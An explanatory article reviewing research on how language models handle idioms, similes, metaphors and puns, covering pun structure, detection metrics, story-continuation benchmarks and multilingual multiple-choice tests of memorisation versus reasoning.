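# How language models interpret and write idioms, metaphors and puns

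## Idioms, metaphors and puns, and what language models are asked to do with them

In figurative language, a speaker means something other than the literal meaning of the words. For example, a person who says that a neighbour kicked the bucket means that the neighbour died. Idioms, metaphors and similes are all figurative in this way. Puns are related, but they use the same words to convey two meanings at once. Researchers use all of these to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because knowing the separate words is not enough to get the meaning. The best-known idioms and puns appear often in the text that models learn from, so a model may answer correctly from memory, and much of the research is aimed at distinguishing remembered answers from those the model worked out.

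### Literal and figurative readings

*It's not Rocket Science* (Chakrabarty, Choi and Shwartz, 2021) gives the example of "chicken feed". Its literal reading, the meaning built from its words, is food for poultry, while its figurative reading, the meaning that convention or context gives it, is a laughably small sum of money. A figurative reading usually keeps some tie to the literal one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor*, taking an expression figuratively means reinterpreting it in a way that departs from a literal reading but still draws on it.

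An idiom is a fixed expression with a conventional figurative meaning. For example, people say "break a leg" to wish a performer luck. The wording allows little change, so "fracture a leg" does not have this meaning.

A metaphor describes one thing as though it were another, as when Romeo says that Juliet is the sun. No dictionary lists what Romeo means. The philosopher Stanley Cavell offered a paraphrase (Juliet is the warmth of Romeo's world, his day begins with her, and so on) and thought the "and so on" belonged there because a good metaphor keeps yielding more meanings. Fresh metaphors are therefore harder to test than idioms, because a fresh metaphor has several good paraphrases and, unlike an idiom, no listed meaning to mark answers against.

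A simile openly compares two unlike things, usually with "like" or "as". In "He feels like a high mountain lake without a wind stirring it", the reader has to supply the shared property, which is calm. *On Simile* (Israel, Harding and Tobin, 2004) explains how similes differ from ordinary comparisons. "Max is as tall as Mortimer" leaves open whether Mortimer is tall, but an argument "as clear as glass" is very clear, because the simile treats glass as the model of clearness. A simile is also not always a metaphor with "like" added. Two bears can sit facing each other like two matrons having tea, but it would be peculiar to say that the bears were matrons.

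### Meanings that the parts do not give

Most language is compositional, which means that an expression's structure and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) connects this principle with people's ability to understand sentences they have never encountered before. An expression is non-compositional when its meaning does not follow from the meanings of its parts. For example, someone who knows English grammar and the words "kick" and "bucket" could not work out from these that "kick the bucket" means "die".

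Phrases vary in how far their meaning follows from their words. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) gave its human judges a three-step scale for this. "Brown dog" is fully compositional. "Balance sheet" is somewhat compositional, since the words make sense once one knows what the thing is. "Ivory tower", for being out of touch with ordinary people, is non-compositional. Idioms vary along the same scale. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, contrast "kick the bucket", whose words give almost no clue to its meaning, with "every cloud has a silver lining", where a reader who takes the cloud for trouble and the silver for something good can work out most of the meaning.

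Linguists also ask whether an idiom's meaning, once known, can be divided among its words. Nunberg, Sag and Wasow (1994), in *Idioms*, say it can for "pull strings" but not for "saw logs". Mi, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis*, call this property decomposability and give "spill the beans" as a clear case, with "spill" standing for revealing and "beans" for secrets. A decomposable idiom can still be hard to guess. Hardly anyone could work out unaided that "beans" stands for secrets, though the match is obvious once they know what the whole idiom means.

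Decomposability may also affect an idiom's grammar. "The question was popped by him" still describes a proposal of marriage, whereas "the bucket was kicked by him" has only its literal meaning. Linguists disagree about why. Some argue that an idiom can change form because its parts carry meaning, while others argue that speakers simply repeat the forms they have heard.

For testing models, it matters more whether an idiom's meaning can be guessed from its words. A model could explain "silver lining" correctly from memory or by reasoning about the words, but a correct explanation of "kick the bucket" without surrounding text almost has to come from memory.

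### The structure of a pun

Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A good pun is its own reword*, describe a pun with four parts: the pun word (w_p), which appears in the text; the alternative word (w_a), which the pun word calls to mind; and a sense for each (S_p and S_a). They also include the context words, the other words in the sentence that support one sense or the other.

In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) apply this scheme to "I bought a boat because it was for sail". The pun word is "sail" (travelling by boat), and the alternative word is "sale" (being on offer to buyers). "Boat" supports the sailing sense, "bought" supports the selling sense, and the frame "it was for" accepts either word. Replacing "boat" with "lamp" removes the support for the sailing sense, so "sail" in "I bought a lamp because it was for sail" is just a spelling mistake.

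The boat sentence is a homophonic pun, which plays on two differently spelled words that sound alike or nearly alike. Many papers call such puns heterographic. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists homophonic and heterographic puns as separate categories. Its homophonic example is dentists who dislike a hard day at the "orifice" (office), and its heterographic example is a missing "peace" (piece) of a puzzle. But "orifice" and "office" also differ in spelling, so one name can cover both categories.

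In "I was wondering why the ball was getting bigger; then it hit me", another of Zangari and Marcuzzo's examples, the pun word and the alternative word are both "hit". "Getting bigger" supports the sense of a physical blow, since a ball that seems to grow is usually approaching. "Wondering" supports the sense of a sudden realisation. The reference of "it" also changes, from the ball to the answer. A pun like this, on two senses of the same written word, is called homographic.

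"It hit me" is also a stock figurative phrase for realising something, and the joke draws on the literal meaning that readers normally ignore. Su and colleagues give a similar example, in which glue salesmen "stick to their word". A reader can ignore an idiom's literal meaning without losing anything, but needs both the literal and figurative meanings to understand a pun on it.

### What a language model does with text

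A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between token positions, so that in "kick the bucket" the numbers for "bucket" come to depend on "kick". After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To write, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

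Training on a very large amount of text adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. After "every cloud has a silver", a well-trained model should put most of its probability on "lining". Researchers often convert a token's probability to surprisal, which is its negative logarithm. In base 2, a token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10. Some models, the best known being BERT, instead learn to fill in a hidden token from the text on both sides of it.

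This training procedure doesn't label idioms. "Kick the bucket" could equally describe a foot and a pail, and anything the model learns about its figurative meaning comes from the words that tend to appear around it. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) point out in *Who's Laughing Now?*, their survey of computational humour, that writing jokes poses a further difficulty because training favours likely text, while a joke has to break an expectation.

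Researchers mainly use prompting or fine-tuning to get a trained model to do a particular task. Prompting means giving the model an instruction or question as text, without changing its internal numbers. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, and a few-shot prompt adds a handful of solved examples. Fine-tuning changes the numbers by training the model further on a collection of examples. This can make the model specialize in the task, but it may also learn quirks of that collection.

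### The tasks

In one task, the model continues a story by choosing between two candidates for the next sentence or writing its own. In an example from Chakrabarty and colleagues, a boy admits to having made a thousand dollars from a fixed fight, and the gangster Lucky Luciano laughs and calls it chicken feed. One candidate is advice to hold out for more next time, which fits because Luciano finds the sum tiny. The other is a guess that taking the dive paid better than fighting would have, which doesn't fit. The model doesn't have to define "chicken feed", but it has to use the meaning to continue the story.

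A more direct task is to pick an idiom's meaning from a list. Kim and colleagues offer five options. The four wrong ones are the meanings of other idioms, two of them close to the tested idiom's literal meaning and two close to its figurative meaning. They separately check whether the model has memorised an idiom by seeing if it supplies the last word when given the rest. This shows only that the model knows the idiom's wording, not necessarily its meaning.

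Some tasks are specific to puns. In detection, the model decides whether a text contains a pun. The test sentences usually come from SemEval-2017, a shared competition for language-processing systems, and the non-puns among them are often far from plain prose. Xu and colleagues give the example of "A man's home is his castle", a proverb built on a metaphor, which should be classified as not a pun. In location, the model names the pun word and the alternative word. In explanation, it also gives the senses, either as a dictionary sense for each word (a task that many papers call interpretation) or in a few sentences on why the line is funny.

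Researchers typically ask a model to write a pun by giving it the two words to play on and their senses. In an example from Xu and colleagues' paper, the words are "peace" (freedom from disputes) and "piece" (a separate part of a whole), and a sample answer is "When the pie was divided, everyone had a peace." A stricter version of the task also specifies context words, such as "life" and "puzzle".

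Some of these tasks provide stronger evidence than others. Random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right when the answers are evenly split. Loakman and colleagues regard explanation as the safer test, because a model is very unlikely to produce a coherent account of a joke by chance, although marking such accounts takes far more labour. Explanation is less effective at ruling out memorisation, since the training text may already contain an explanation of a much-repeated pun.

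### Precision, recall and F1

When a model chooses from a list, it is usually scored on accuracy, the share of answers it gets right. Random guessing scores 50 per cent with two options and 20 per cent with five. Detection needs more careful scoring, because a model can miss puns or label ordinary text as a pun.

Precision is the share of sentences labelled puns that are puns. Recall is the share of the puns that the detector found. Suppose that a test has 100 sentences, 25 of them puns, and a detector calls every sentence a pun. It has found all 25, so its recall is a perfect 1. But only 25 of its 100 labels are right, so its precision is 0.25. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

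F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This comes to 0.4, whereas an ordinary average would give a misleadingly high 0.625. A more selective detector that labels 20 sentences as puns, 15 of them correctly, would have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of about 0.67.

How good an F1 score is depends on the share of puns in the test set. If half of the sentences are puns, the detector that labels every sentence a pun has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, the same F1 as the selective detector on the earlier test. Zangari and Marcuzzo's own collection has this balance, with 128 puns and a rewritten non-pun for each, so a detector can reach an F1 of 0.67 on it without being able to tell puns from non-puns. Xu and colleagues report both recall, which they call the true positive rate, and the true negative rate, which is the share of non-puns that a model correctly rejects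 and is zero for a detector that labels everything a pun.

### Four things "understanding" could mean

Loakman and colleagues quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as saying, "if it can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand". Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "understand" means. The word can refer to at least four abilities, and a model could have some of them without the rest.

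The least demanding task is recalling a stored meaning. A model trained on many texts where "kick the bucket" appears near talk of death can return "to die", much as a dictionary would. People also recall this meaning rather than work it out from the words, so doing so seems legitimate. But it is little evidence of what the model would do with an unfamiliar phrase.

Inferring an idiom's meaning from its context and its words takes more than recalling it. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Cooper of how people who speak English as a second language handle idioms they do not know. One participant read "robbing the cradle" in a sentence about a man dating a sixteen-year-old girl. The participant associated the cradle with babies and babies with youth, then used the rest of the sentence to infer that the idiom meant dating a very young person. Inference and recall give the same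 answer for a famous idiom, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one produced it.

Handling new cases removes that ambiguity. For example, Chakrabarty and colleagues collected the simile "like a street-bought Rolex", which describes somebody or something fake or cheap. A reader understands it by knowing what sort of watch people sell on the street. If the phrase is new to the model, the model has no stored meaning to rely on. But it is hard to check whether a phrase is new to a model trained on a large part of the web.

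Models are also asked to recognize when a pun is absent. Changing one word of the boat pun gives "I bought a boat because it was for racing," which keeps the sentence's structure and subject but loses the pun. A person who understood the original can see this immediately. A model that has only learned to associate such sentences with the label "pun" might still call it one, and might even invent a second meaning to justify the answer. Zangari and Marcuzzo make test items this way, in one case replacing "attention", the word the double meaning depended on, with "ukulele".

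## Continuing a story that turns on an idiom or a simile

Most early research on idioms tested whether a program could identify a phrase as figurative in a given sentence. Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to test interpretation. They reasoned that a model that understands an idiom should be able to predict what is likely to happen after somebody uses it. They took their two tasks, choosing a continuation and writing one, from the Story Cloze Test, which uses short everyday stories in literal language.

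### Collecting the stories

The researchers took 554 English idioms and their definitions from online idiom dictionaries. They then searched the Toronto Book Corpus, a collection of 11,038 independently published e-books, for sentences containing these idioms, and kept each sentence with the four before it. After discarding incoherent passages, they had 1,455 short stories averaging 80 words. The idiom is always in the last sentence, so the continuation has to respond to it.

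The continuations came from 117 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Each worker read a story and the idiom's definition, then wrote one plausible and one implausible next sentence. Workers were instructed to write sentences that depended on the right interpretation without giving it away. In the "chicken feed" story, for example, both continuations are about taking a dive for money, so a model can't choose between them by topic. They differ in whether a thousand dollars counts as a lot.

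Three or four workers wrote continuations for each story, which gave 5,101 pairs of stories and continuations. The workers also flagged passages that used the phrase literally, such as one where somebody actually runs a mile, and the researchers removed 12 of these.

Fresh similes have no dictionary definition, so the researchers searched the same books for similes that state the shared property, such as "as calm as a high mountain lake". They then deleted the adjective and used it as the answer key. They collected 520 similes this way and had ten workers write continuations for each story, for a total of 4,996 pairs.

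No idiom or simile appears in both the training and test sets, so a model fine-tuned on these stories can't learn the meaning of "chicken feed" from a training story and reuse it in a test story. The idiom may still have appeared in the model's pretraining data.

### How second-language readers work out idioms

The idea of copying human readers came from an earlier paper, *Still a Pain in the Neck* (2019), which suggested looking at how people handle idioms they don't know. The paper tested the lists of numbers that language models of the time produced for words and phrases. These were about as good as people at showing that a word had shifted its meaning, like "flea" in "flea market", but much worse at revealing meanings that a phrase leaves implicit.

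Chakrabarty and colleagues drew on a study by Cooper (1999), *Processing of Idioms by L2 Learners of English*. Cooper gave 18 adult learners 20 common idioms, each in a written context, and asked them to think aloud as they looked for the meaning. Most tried several strategies by trial and error. The most common was guessing from the context, which Chakrabarty and colleagues report led to a successful interpretation 57 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for relying on the literal meanings of the words.

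Cooper's 57 and 22 percent may be each strategy's share of the correct answers rather than its success rate. Aljabri reports shares of this kind, which add up to 100, in *Understanding EFL Students' Processing of Idiomatic Expressions Out of Context*, a similar study of 20 Saudi students. If Cooper's figures are also shares, context leads partly because learners used it most often.

The sentences around the idioms also helped a lot. Obern (2015), in *Processing of American Idioms by Native Speakers of Brazilian Portuguese*, repeated half of Cooper's test with nine people. In one item, Kay "let the cat out of the bag when she revealed the surprise", which practically defines the idiom. When Aljabri removed the context, students relied mostly on literal meanings and got only 112 of 400 answers right.

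The best strategy therefore depends on what information the reader has. The stories in the 2021 dataset come from fiction, whose writers had no particular reason to explain their idioms, so context may help less there than it did in Cooper's test.

Readers can also think of a similar idiom in their own language, a strategy the 2021 study left out. Aljabri's students found "reach for the stars" the easiest of the 20 idioms. They had never heard it, but Arabic has a very similar one.

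### Turning the strategies into models

Chakrabarty and colleagues built one model for each of the two strategies. Both models get extra information from programs that generate commonsense facts. COMET is a language model that other researchers trained on databases of such facts so that it can generate new ones. ParaCOMET is a version that works on whole paragraphs and generates facts about events and people.

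The literal model uses COMET. For an idiom such as "run the gauntlet", COMET generates statements about "run" and "gauntlet": what each is used for, desires, is like, is made of and can do, and where it is found. For a simile, COMET generates 12 properties of the thing named in the comparison, such as a "psychic whirlpool".

The context model uses ParaCOMET, which reads every sentence of the story except the last, which contains the idiom. ParaCOMET then generates 12 statements, two each about the narrator's intentions, needs, character, wants and reactions, and two about what happens to the narrator. Neither model receives the idiom's definition.

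To choose a continuation, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They made a separate input for each generated statement, or inference, consisting of the inference, the story and one candidate continuation. RoBERTa gives each input a score, and the program adds up the scores for each candidate:

s_i = score(inference 1, story, continuation i) + … + score(inference 12, story, continuation i)

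The candidate with the higher total wins. The small example below uses three inferences instead of 12, and all the inferences and numbers are invented.

| Inference (invented) | "Hold out for more next time" | "You made more than a fighter would" |
|---|---|---|
| Feed is used for raising animals | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A chicken can lay eggs | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Feed is cheap | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.5 |

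Two of the three inferences support the wrong continuation, but the third, about cheapness, supports the right one strongly enough to outweigh them. The method doesn't remove irrelevant inferences, so the model has to learn during fine-tuning to give them little weight.

Writing works in a similar way, one token at a time. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The program runs it on 12 inputs, each with a different inference followed by the story. For each input, the model scores every token in the vocabulary. The program sums each token's 12 scores, turns the totals into probabilities and picks a token. It then adds that token to the end of all 12 inputs and repeats the process.

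The formula for turning total scores z into probabilities is called softmax:

P(token) = e^z(token) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

Suppose the continuation so far is "You should have asked for" and only three next words are possible. The scores are again invented.

| | more | corn | it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With inference 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| With inference 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| With inference 3 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
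| Total | 5.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

"Corn" would have a probability of 55 per cent with inference 2 alone, but with the total scores it has only 3 per cent, and "more" has 94 per cent. Adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the separate probabilities and rescaling them, so a word that is very unlikely given any one inference is unlikely overall.

Adding scores also makes the output less random. If all 12 runs gave identical scores, the gaps between words would become 12 times as large, and the top word would nearly always be chosen. So the models with inferences differ from plain GPT-2 XL in randomness as well as in the information they use.

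### Choosing a continuation

The table gives the percentage of test items that each model got right.

| Model | Idioms | Similes |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commoner answer | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 54.1 | 51.7 |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 60.2 | 62.4 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned without the story | 65.0 | 67.9 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 82.0 | 80.4 |
| Context model | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| Literal model | 83.5 | 80.6 |
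| People | 92.0 | 95.0 |

GPT-3 was OpenAI's much larger model from 2020. In the zero-shot test, the researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two continuations and took the more likely one as its answer. In the few-shot test, they showed it six solved examples and asked for the number of the right answer, and it did worse. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that comparing probabilities is close to what GPT-3 learned to do in training, whereas the few-shot prompt required it to learn a new task from only six examples.

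The most revealing result is probably that a RoBERTa model scored 65.0 per cent when it saw only the two continuations. Without the story it had no idiom to interpret, so it must have used differences in how people write sensible and silly sentences, such as tone or choice of words. The full RoBERTa model beat guessing on idioms by 32 points, and 15 of those were available without reading the story. Zero-shot GPT-3 scored lower than the continuation-only model, even though it had the story.

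The gains from adding knowledge were small. The literal model's 1.5-point lead over plain RoBERTa on idioms is about 23 of the 1,542 test items. The researchers call it significant at the 0.07 level, which is looser than the usual 0.05. On similes, the literal model gained 0.2 points and the context model lost 0.5.

It is also hard to tell why the inferences helped when they did. In one story, Carmen says that since Dominic isn't "up for grabs" anymore, she will concentrate on something else. When COMET supplied the inference that grabs are capable of "hold on to", the model correctly chose a continuation about other available bachelors. With a different inference, that a grab desires making money, it chose wrongly. The first inference has some connection with being available, but it would hardly help a person who didn't know the idiom.

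The human score is the average for two native speakers, who didn't see the definitions. They beat the best model by 8.5 points on idioms and 14.4 on similes. The gap may be larger for similes because the models had already learned some of the common idioms.

### Writing a continuation

For the writing task, crowd workers read 50 idiom stories and 50 simile stories with the continuations, along with the meaning of each expression. Three workers judged each continuation, and the majority decided whether it was plausible. These are the percentages that they accepted:

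| Writer | Idioms | Similes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | 56 | 60 |
| With context inferences | 68 | 68 |
| With literal inferences | 48 | 76 |
| People | 80 | 88 |

The context model's 12-point lead over plain GPT-2 XL on idioms amounts to a difference of only six stories out of 50. A separate comparison gives firmer support. Workers saw the three models' continuations side by side for 100 other samples of idiom stories and picked the best. They preferred the context model's in 45 per cent of cases, plain GPT-2 XL's in 15 per cent and the literal model's in 13 per cent. For 75 simile stories, they preferred the literal model's in 46.7 per cent of cases, and neither of the others reached 20 per cent.

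Less random word choice can't fully explain these gains, because the literal model also chose words less randomly and still did worse than plain GPT-2 XL on idioms.

Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that these results match what people do. Context worked best for idioms, as in Cooper's study, while literal properties worked best for similes, which people interpret by looking for a shared property, according to other research. But for idioms, the match holds only in the writing task. In the choosing task, the literal model scored 83.5 per cent and the context model 82.8, a difference of about 11 items, which is too small to show that either strategy is better.

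The tasks may differ because literal inferences could cause more errors in writing. When a model chooses between two finished sentences about money, a fact about chickens can't affect its choice much, but when it writes its own sentence, that fact can lead it to write about chickens. The study didn't test this explanation.

The result for similes is less surprising. The researchers deleted a property from each simile and then used COMET to generate properties of the thing in the comparison, so the literal model was receiving guesses at the missing word.

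On idioms, the human judges clearly preferred the context model's continuations, but plain GPT-2 XL scored higher on two automatic measures, ROUGE-L (15.9 to 15.4) and BERTScore (54.2 to 52.6). ROUGE-L measures how much of the wording of a human-written continuation appears, in the same order, in the model's version. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of the two. A story can continue in many sensible ways, and both measures give a low score to a good continuation that differs from the human-written one.

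Human judgements also have a problem, because they reflect general writing ability as well as understanding of the idiom. For the "chicken feed" story, plain GPT-2 XL wrote "He was lucky he made so little". This correctly treats the thousand dollars as a small sum, but it is an odd reply. The judges preferred the context model's sentence, in which Luciano made much more by fixing cars or selling drugs.

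Still, most of the rejected idiom continuations did get the idiom wrong. Chakrabarty and colleagues sorted the rejected continuations from the best model for each task. Of the context model's rejected idiom continuations, 72 per cent conflicted with the figurative meaning, 14 per cent with the story, and 14 per cent had language errors. After a story in which two characters are "thick as thieves", meaning very close friends, the model wrote that they were always looking for opportunities to steal.

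Of the literal model's rejected simile continuations, 50 per cent conflicted with the simile and 33 per cent with the story. In one story, dogs run around a park while their owners stand "like a scarecrow convention". The model's continuation had the humans jumping and barking. It mixed up the characters, an error in following the story that has little to do with figurative language. These percentages are based on small counts, since the judges rejected only 16 of the context model's 50 idiom continuations and 12 of the literal model's 50 simile continuations.

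### Later tests with stories and conversations

There seem to be no published results for recent large models on these stories, so it isn't known how much of the gap between models and people remains. Later studies have used similar tasks with different texts.

In *Generating Continuations in Multilingual Idiomatic Contexts*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2023) tested whether models are worse at continuing a text after an idiom than after the same phrase used literally. For instance, "night owl" can mean a person who stays up late, but Night Owl is also the name of a security system. They tested GPT-2, a similar small model called OPT and two versions of GPT-3 on English and Portuguese. The scores for idiomatic and literal texts never differed by more than about 0.02, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

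This is weak evidence that idioms cause no extra difficulty. The study used ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a similar overlap measure, and the ROUGE-L scores were around 0.1 for every model and text. A measure that barely separates GPT-2 from the much larger GPT-3 could easily miss a misunderstood idiom. The texts were also ordinary passages whose next sentence didn't have to depend on the phrase, whereas workers in the 2021 study had written continuations that depended on it. Pokharel and Agrawal also had two people rate 25 of the English continuations. The raters gave the top score for relevance in 16 of 24 ratings after idioms and 10 of 26 after literal phrases, but they marked language errors in 45 of the 50 ratings.

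The closest evidence for newer models comes from a multiple-choice task. In *Comparative Study of Multilingual Idioms and Similes in Large Language Models*, Khoshtab, Namazifard and colleagues (2024) gave models short conversations ending in a proverb and asked which of two interpretations was right. In one conversation, two people agree to swap a pen for a notebook, and one says, "Fair exchange is no robbery." Strong models scored close to the maximum in many languages. The researchers attributed this to the proverbs and their meanings being in the training data.

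Similes left more room for improvement, at least for small models. Khoshtab and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, in this case by explaining what the simile means and how the comparison works. On 200 English similes, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2-7B, a small model from Alibaba, from 65.1 to 83.0 per cent. The accuracy of Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 70B fell from 91.3 to 88.3 per cent, a difference of about six similes. The reasoning prompt also contained a solved example, which may account for some of the small model's gain.

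### Hints from earlier mistakes

A more recent attempt to add knowledge uses a model's own errors. In *When Meaning Isn't Literal*, Das, Guha and colleagues (2026) collected 3,533 idioms in Hindi, Bengali and Thai, with explanations by human annotators, and fine-tuned several models to explain them. The models still made mistakes. One Bengali idiom, literally about hitting someone with a shoe while smiling sweetly, means to hurt a person while acting polite. A fine-tuned system explained it as a comment on conflicting emotions or unusual behaviour with footwear.

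The researchers' method, HIDE, keeps a store of such mistakes. When a model explains an idiom wrongly, another component compares its explanation with the human one and condenses the difference into a short hint. The system saves the hint with a list of numbers that represents the idiom. For each new idiom, it computes a similar list, finds the stored idiom whose numbers are most similar (measured by cosine similarity), and adds that idiom's hint to the prompt before the model writes its explanation.

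The improvements were small. Word overlap with the human explanations (ROUGE-1) rose from 0.65 to 0.68 for Google's Gemma2-9B and from 0.47 to 0.48 for Mistral-7B, and stayed at 0.42 for LLaMA2-7B. Das and colleagues also had three linguists evaluate 300 idioms. They describe the gains in this evaluation as substantial but don't give the scores.

Even these gains warrant caution. Idioms that look alike can have quite different meanings, so a hint from the nearest idiom might be irrelevant. Such a hint could still raise the overlap score by showing the model how the human explanations are phrased. A comparison with randomly chosen hints would help rule this out. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the store could contain the test idioms. If it did, an idiom could retrieve its own hint, which the system had made using the correct answer.

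### Does added knowledge still help?

Giving models extra knowledge made sense in 2021. GPT-2 XL often failed to interpret idioms correctly, as in the "thick as thieves" example, and clues from the story could make up for some of that. A model that already interprets the phrase as "close friends" gains little from inferences about thieves, which might even mislead it. The near-perfect scores on proverbs suggest that strong models can now interpret most common expressions of this kind.

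Extra knowledge should matter more for fresh similes and for idioms that are rare in the training data. The results are mixed on whether weaker models benefit more from it. Spelling out a simile's meaning helped the small Qwen model a lot, but HIDE helped LLaMA2-7B least, and that was the weakest of the three text models tested with it. A model may need to be fairly capable to use a hint about a different idiom.

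A direct test would be to give a current model the 2021 stories with and without the inferences, and report the results separately for idioms it can and can't define. My guess is that the inferences make little difference for the idioms it can define, but no one seems to have checked.

Knowing an idiom's meaning may also not be enough to judge what can follow it. In *(Don't) Take This Literally*, Pagliai studied replies that continue an idiom as though it were literal. In one dialogue, a speaker worries that an idea for a doctoral project isn't working. The other speaker replies with an Italian idiom, literally "make water from all sides", and advises having large buckets ready. The joke works only if the listener keeps both readings in mind. In another version of the dialogue, a pipe has burst and the same advice is practical.

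Pagliai had people rate how acceptable such replies were for 16 idioms, and collected the same ratings from two OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini. The models' rankings agreed moderately well with people's when the situation was literal, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the joking replies, the correlations were 0.44 to 0.62. People more readily accepted a literal continuation after some idioms than others, depending partly on how plausible the literal reading was and how clearly the words pointed to the figurative one. In the joking dialogues, these differences between idioms affected the models' ratings less, or not at all.

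## Multiple-choice tests of idioms across languages and contexts

People have to write and judge the continuations of stories, which limits how many idioms and languages a study can cover. Multiple-choice questions take much less work. A dictionary of idioms contains the right answers, its other entries can serve as wrong ones, and a program can mark thousands of questions.

A correct answer on a multiple-choice test shows only that the model ranked the right meaning above the other options. The model may have memorized the idiom, worked out its meaning, or just ruled out the alternatives. How much a correct answer shows about the model's grasp of the idiom therefore depends largely on the wrong options.

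### How wrong options set the difficulty

In *To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?*, Akter, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) collected 10,822 Bangla idioms and wrote multiple-choice questions whose wrong options were picked at random from the meanings of other idioms. One question is about an idiom that literally describes a mango preserve made from jackfruit. The options, in translation, are "now and then", "something unseen", "an impossible thing" and "directly, without a go-between". The idiom is a noun phrase, so grammar alone rules out the first and last options. Someone who doesn't know the idiom can then choose "an impossible thing" because a mango preserve can't be made from jackfruit. Akter and colleagues acknowledge that models may be able to solve their questions by elimination.

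The questions were still hard enough that the models' scores differed. On a sample of 1,000 questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 76 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In a second version, several options could be right and the model had to list them all. Gemini's accuracy fell to 55 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 63 to 24 per cent. Elimination helps less in this version because the model must judge every option.

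A choice test can also make a model look worse than it is. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini got 29 per cent of the single-answer questions right, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout got 74 per cent. But when the models had to rewrite sentences without changing what the idiom meant, native speakers gave Phi-4-mini an average of 1.15 out of 2 and Llama 4 Scout 0.92. Phi-4-mini probably understood more than its near-chance score suggests, although the ratings cover only 25 idioms for each model and prompt type, and the sentences supplied some context.

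### Harder options in six languages

Kim and colleagues chose their wrong options more carefully. Their dataset, MIDAS, has 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish, with 8,051 to 13,579 per language. They count proverbs and slang as idioms.

A program picks two wrong options close to the idiom's wording and two close to its true meaning. It does this by turning every idiom and every meaning into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. In an invented example, the wrong options for "kick the bucket" might include hitting something, which is close to the wording, and falling ill, which is close to the true meaning.

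The program skips the most similar 1 per cent of meanings, because some of them might also be correct. In English this removes more than a hundred candidates for each comparison. Skipping them makes the questions fairer but easier, since a model never has to distinguish the right meaning from the ones most like it.

Each question appears three times, with the right answer in a different position each time, and the model gets credit only if it is right all three times. With five options, random guessing gets credit 0.8 per cent of the time (1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5), and a model that always picks the first option gets no credit. The rule is less effective against models that eliminate wrong options. A model that rules out three and guesses between the other two would get credit 12.5 per cent of the time, and one that rules out all four would always get it.

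These are the percentages of questions that each model got right:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 81.7 | 71.8 | 75.5 | 49.9 | 65.6 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.7 | 73.9 | 93.4 | 51.4 | 71.3 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.3 | 83.9 | 95.7 | 55.6 | 75.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.1 | 88.1 | 91.4 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 71.8 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 18 points lower in Korean than in English. The two models from Chinese companies, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, beat it in Chinese. Both results fit the idea that models do better in languages that made up more of their training data. However, the idioms came from a different source in each language, and a thorough national dictionary may list many that few people use. Some of the gap between languages could therefore come from how rare the idioms were.

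### Recall and the last-word test

Kim and colleagues used their last-word test to measure how much of this was due to memorisation. The test counts an idiom as memorised if the model can supply its last word.

Some last words are easy to guess without knowing the idiom, so the researchers first removed very short idioms and those whose last word was close in meaning to an earlier one. They also removed idioms that start the same way, such as "back in the day" and "back in the game", and any whose last word the model could predict from only the few words before it. This left 2,114 of the 9,766 English idioms for GPT-4o. The prediction filter may well have removed some of the best-known idioms, such as "every cloud has a silver lining", because a model might be able to predict "lining" from "silver" alone.

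The researchers then compared equal numbers of memorised and unmemorised idioms. For English, the results in per cent were:

| Model | Idioms memorised | Accuracy, memorised | Accuracy, unmemorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 80.4 | 86.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.7 | 93.4 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.8 | 95.7 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 96.4 | 90.4 |

Every model did better on memorised idioms in all six languages. Kim and colleagues conclude that models combine memory with reasoning. The evidence for memory is good, although memorised idioms are probably also more common, so the models will have seen more examples of how people use them.

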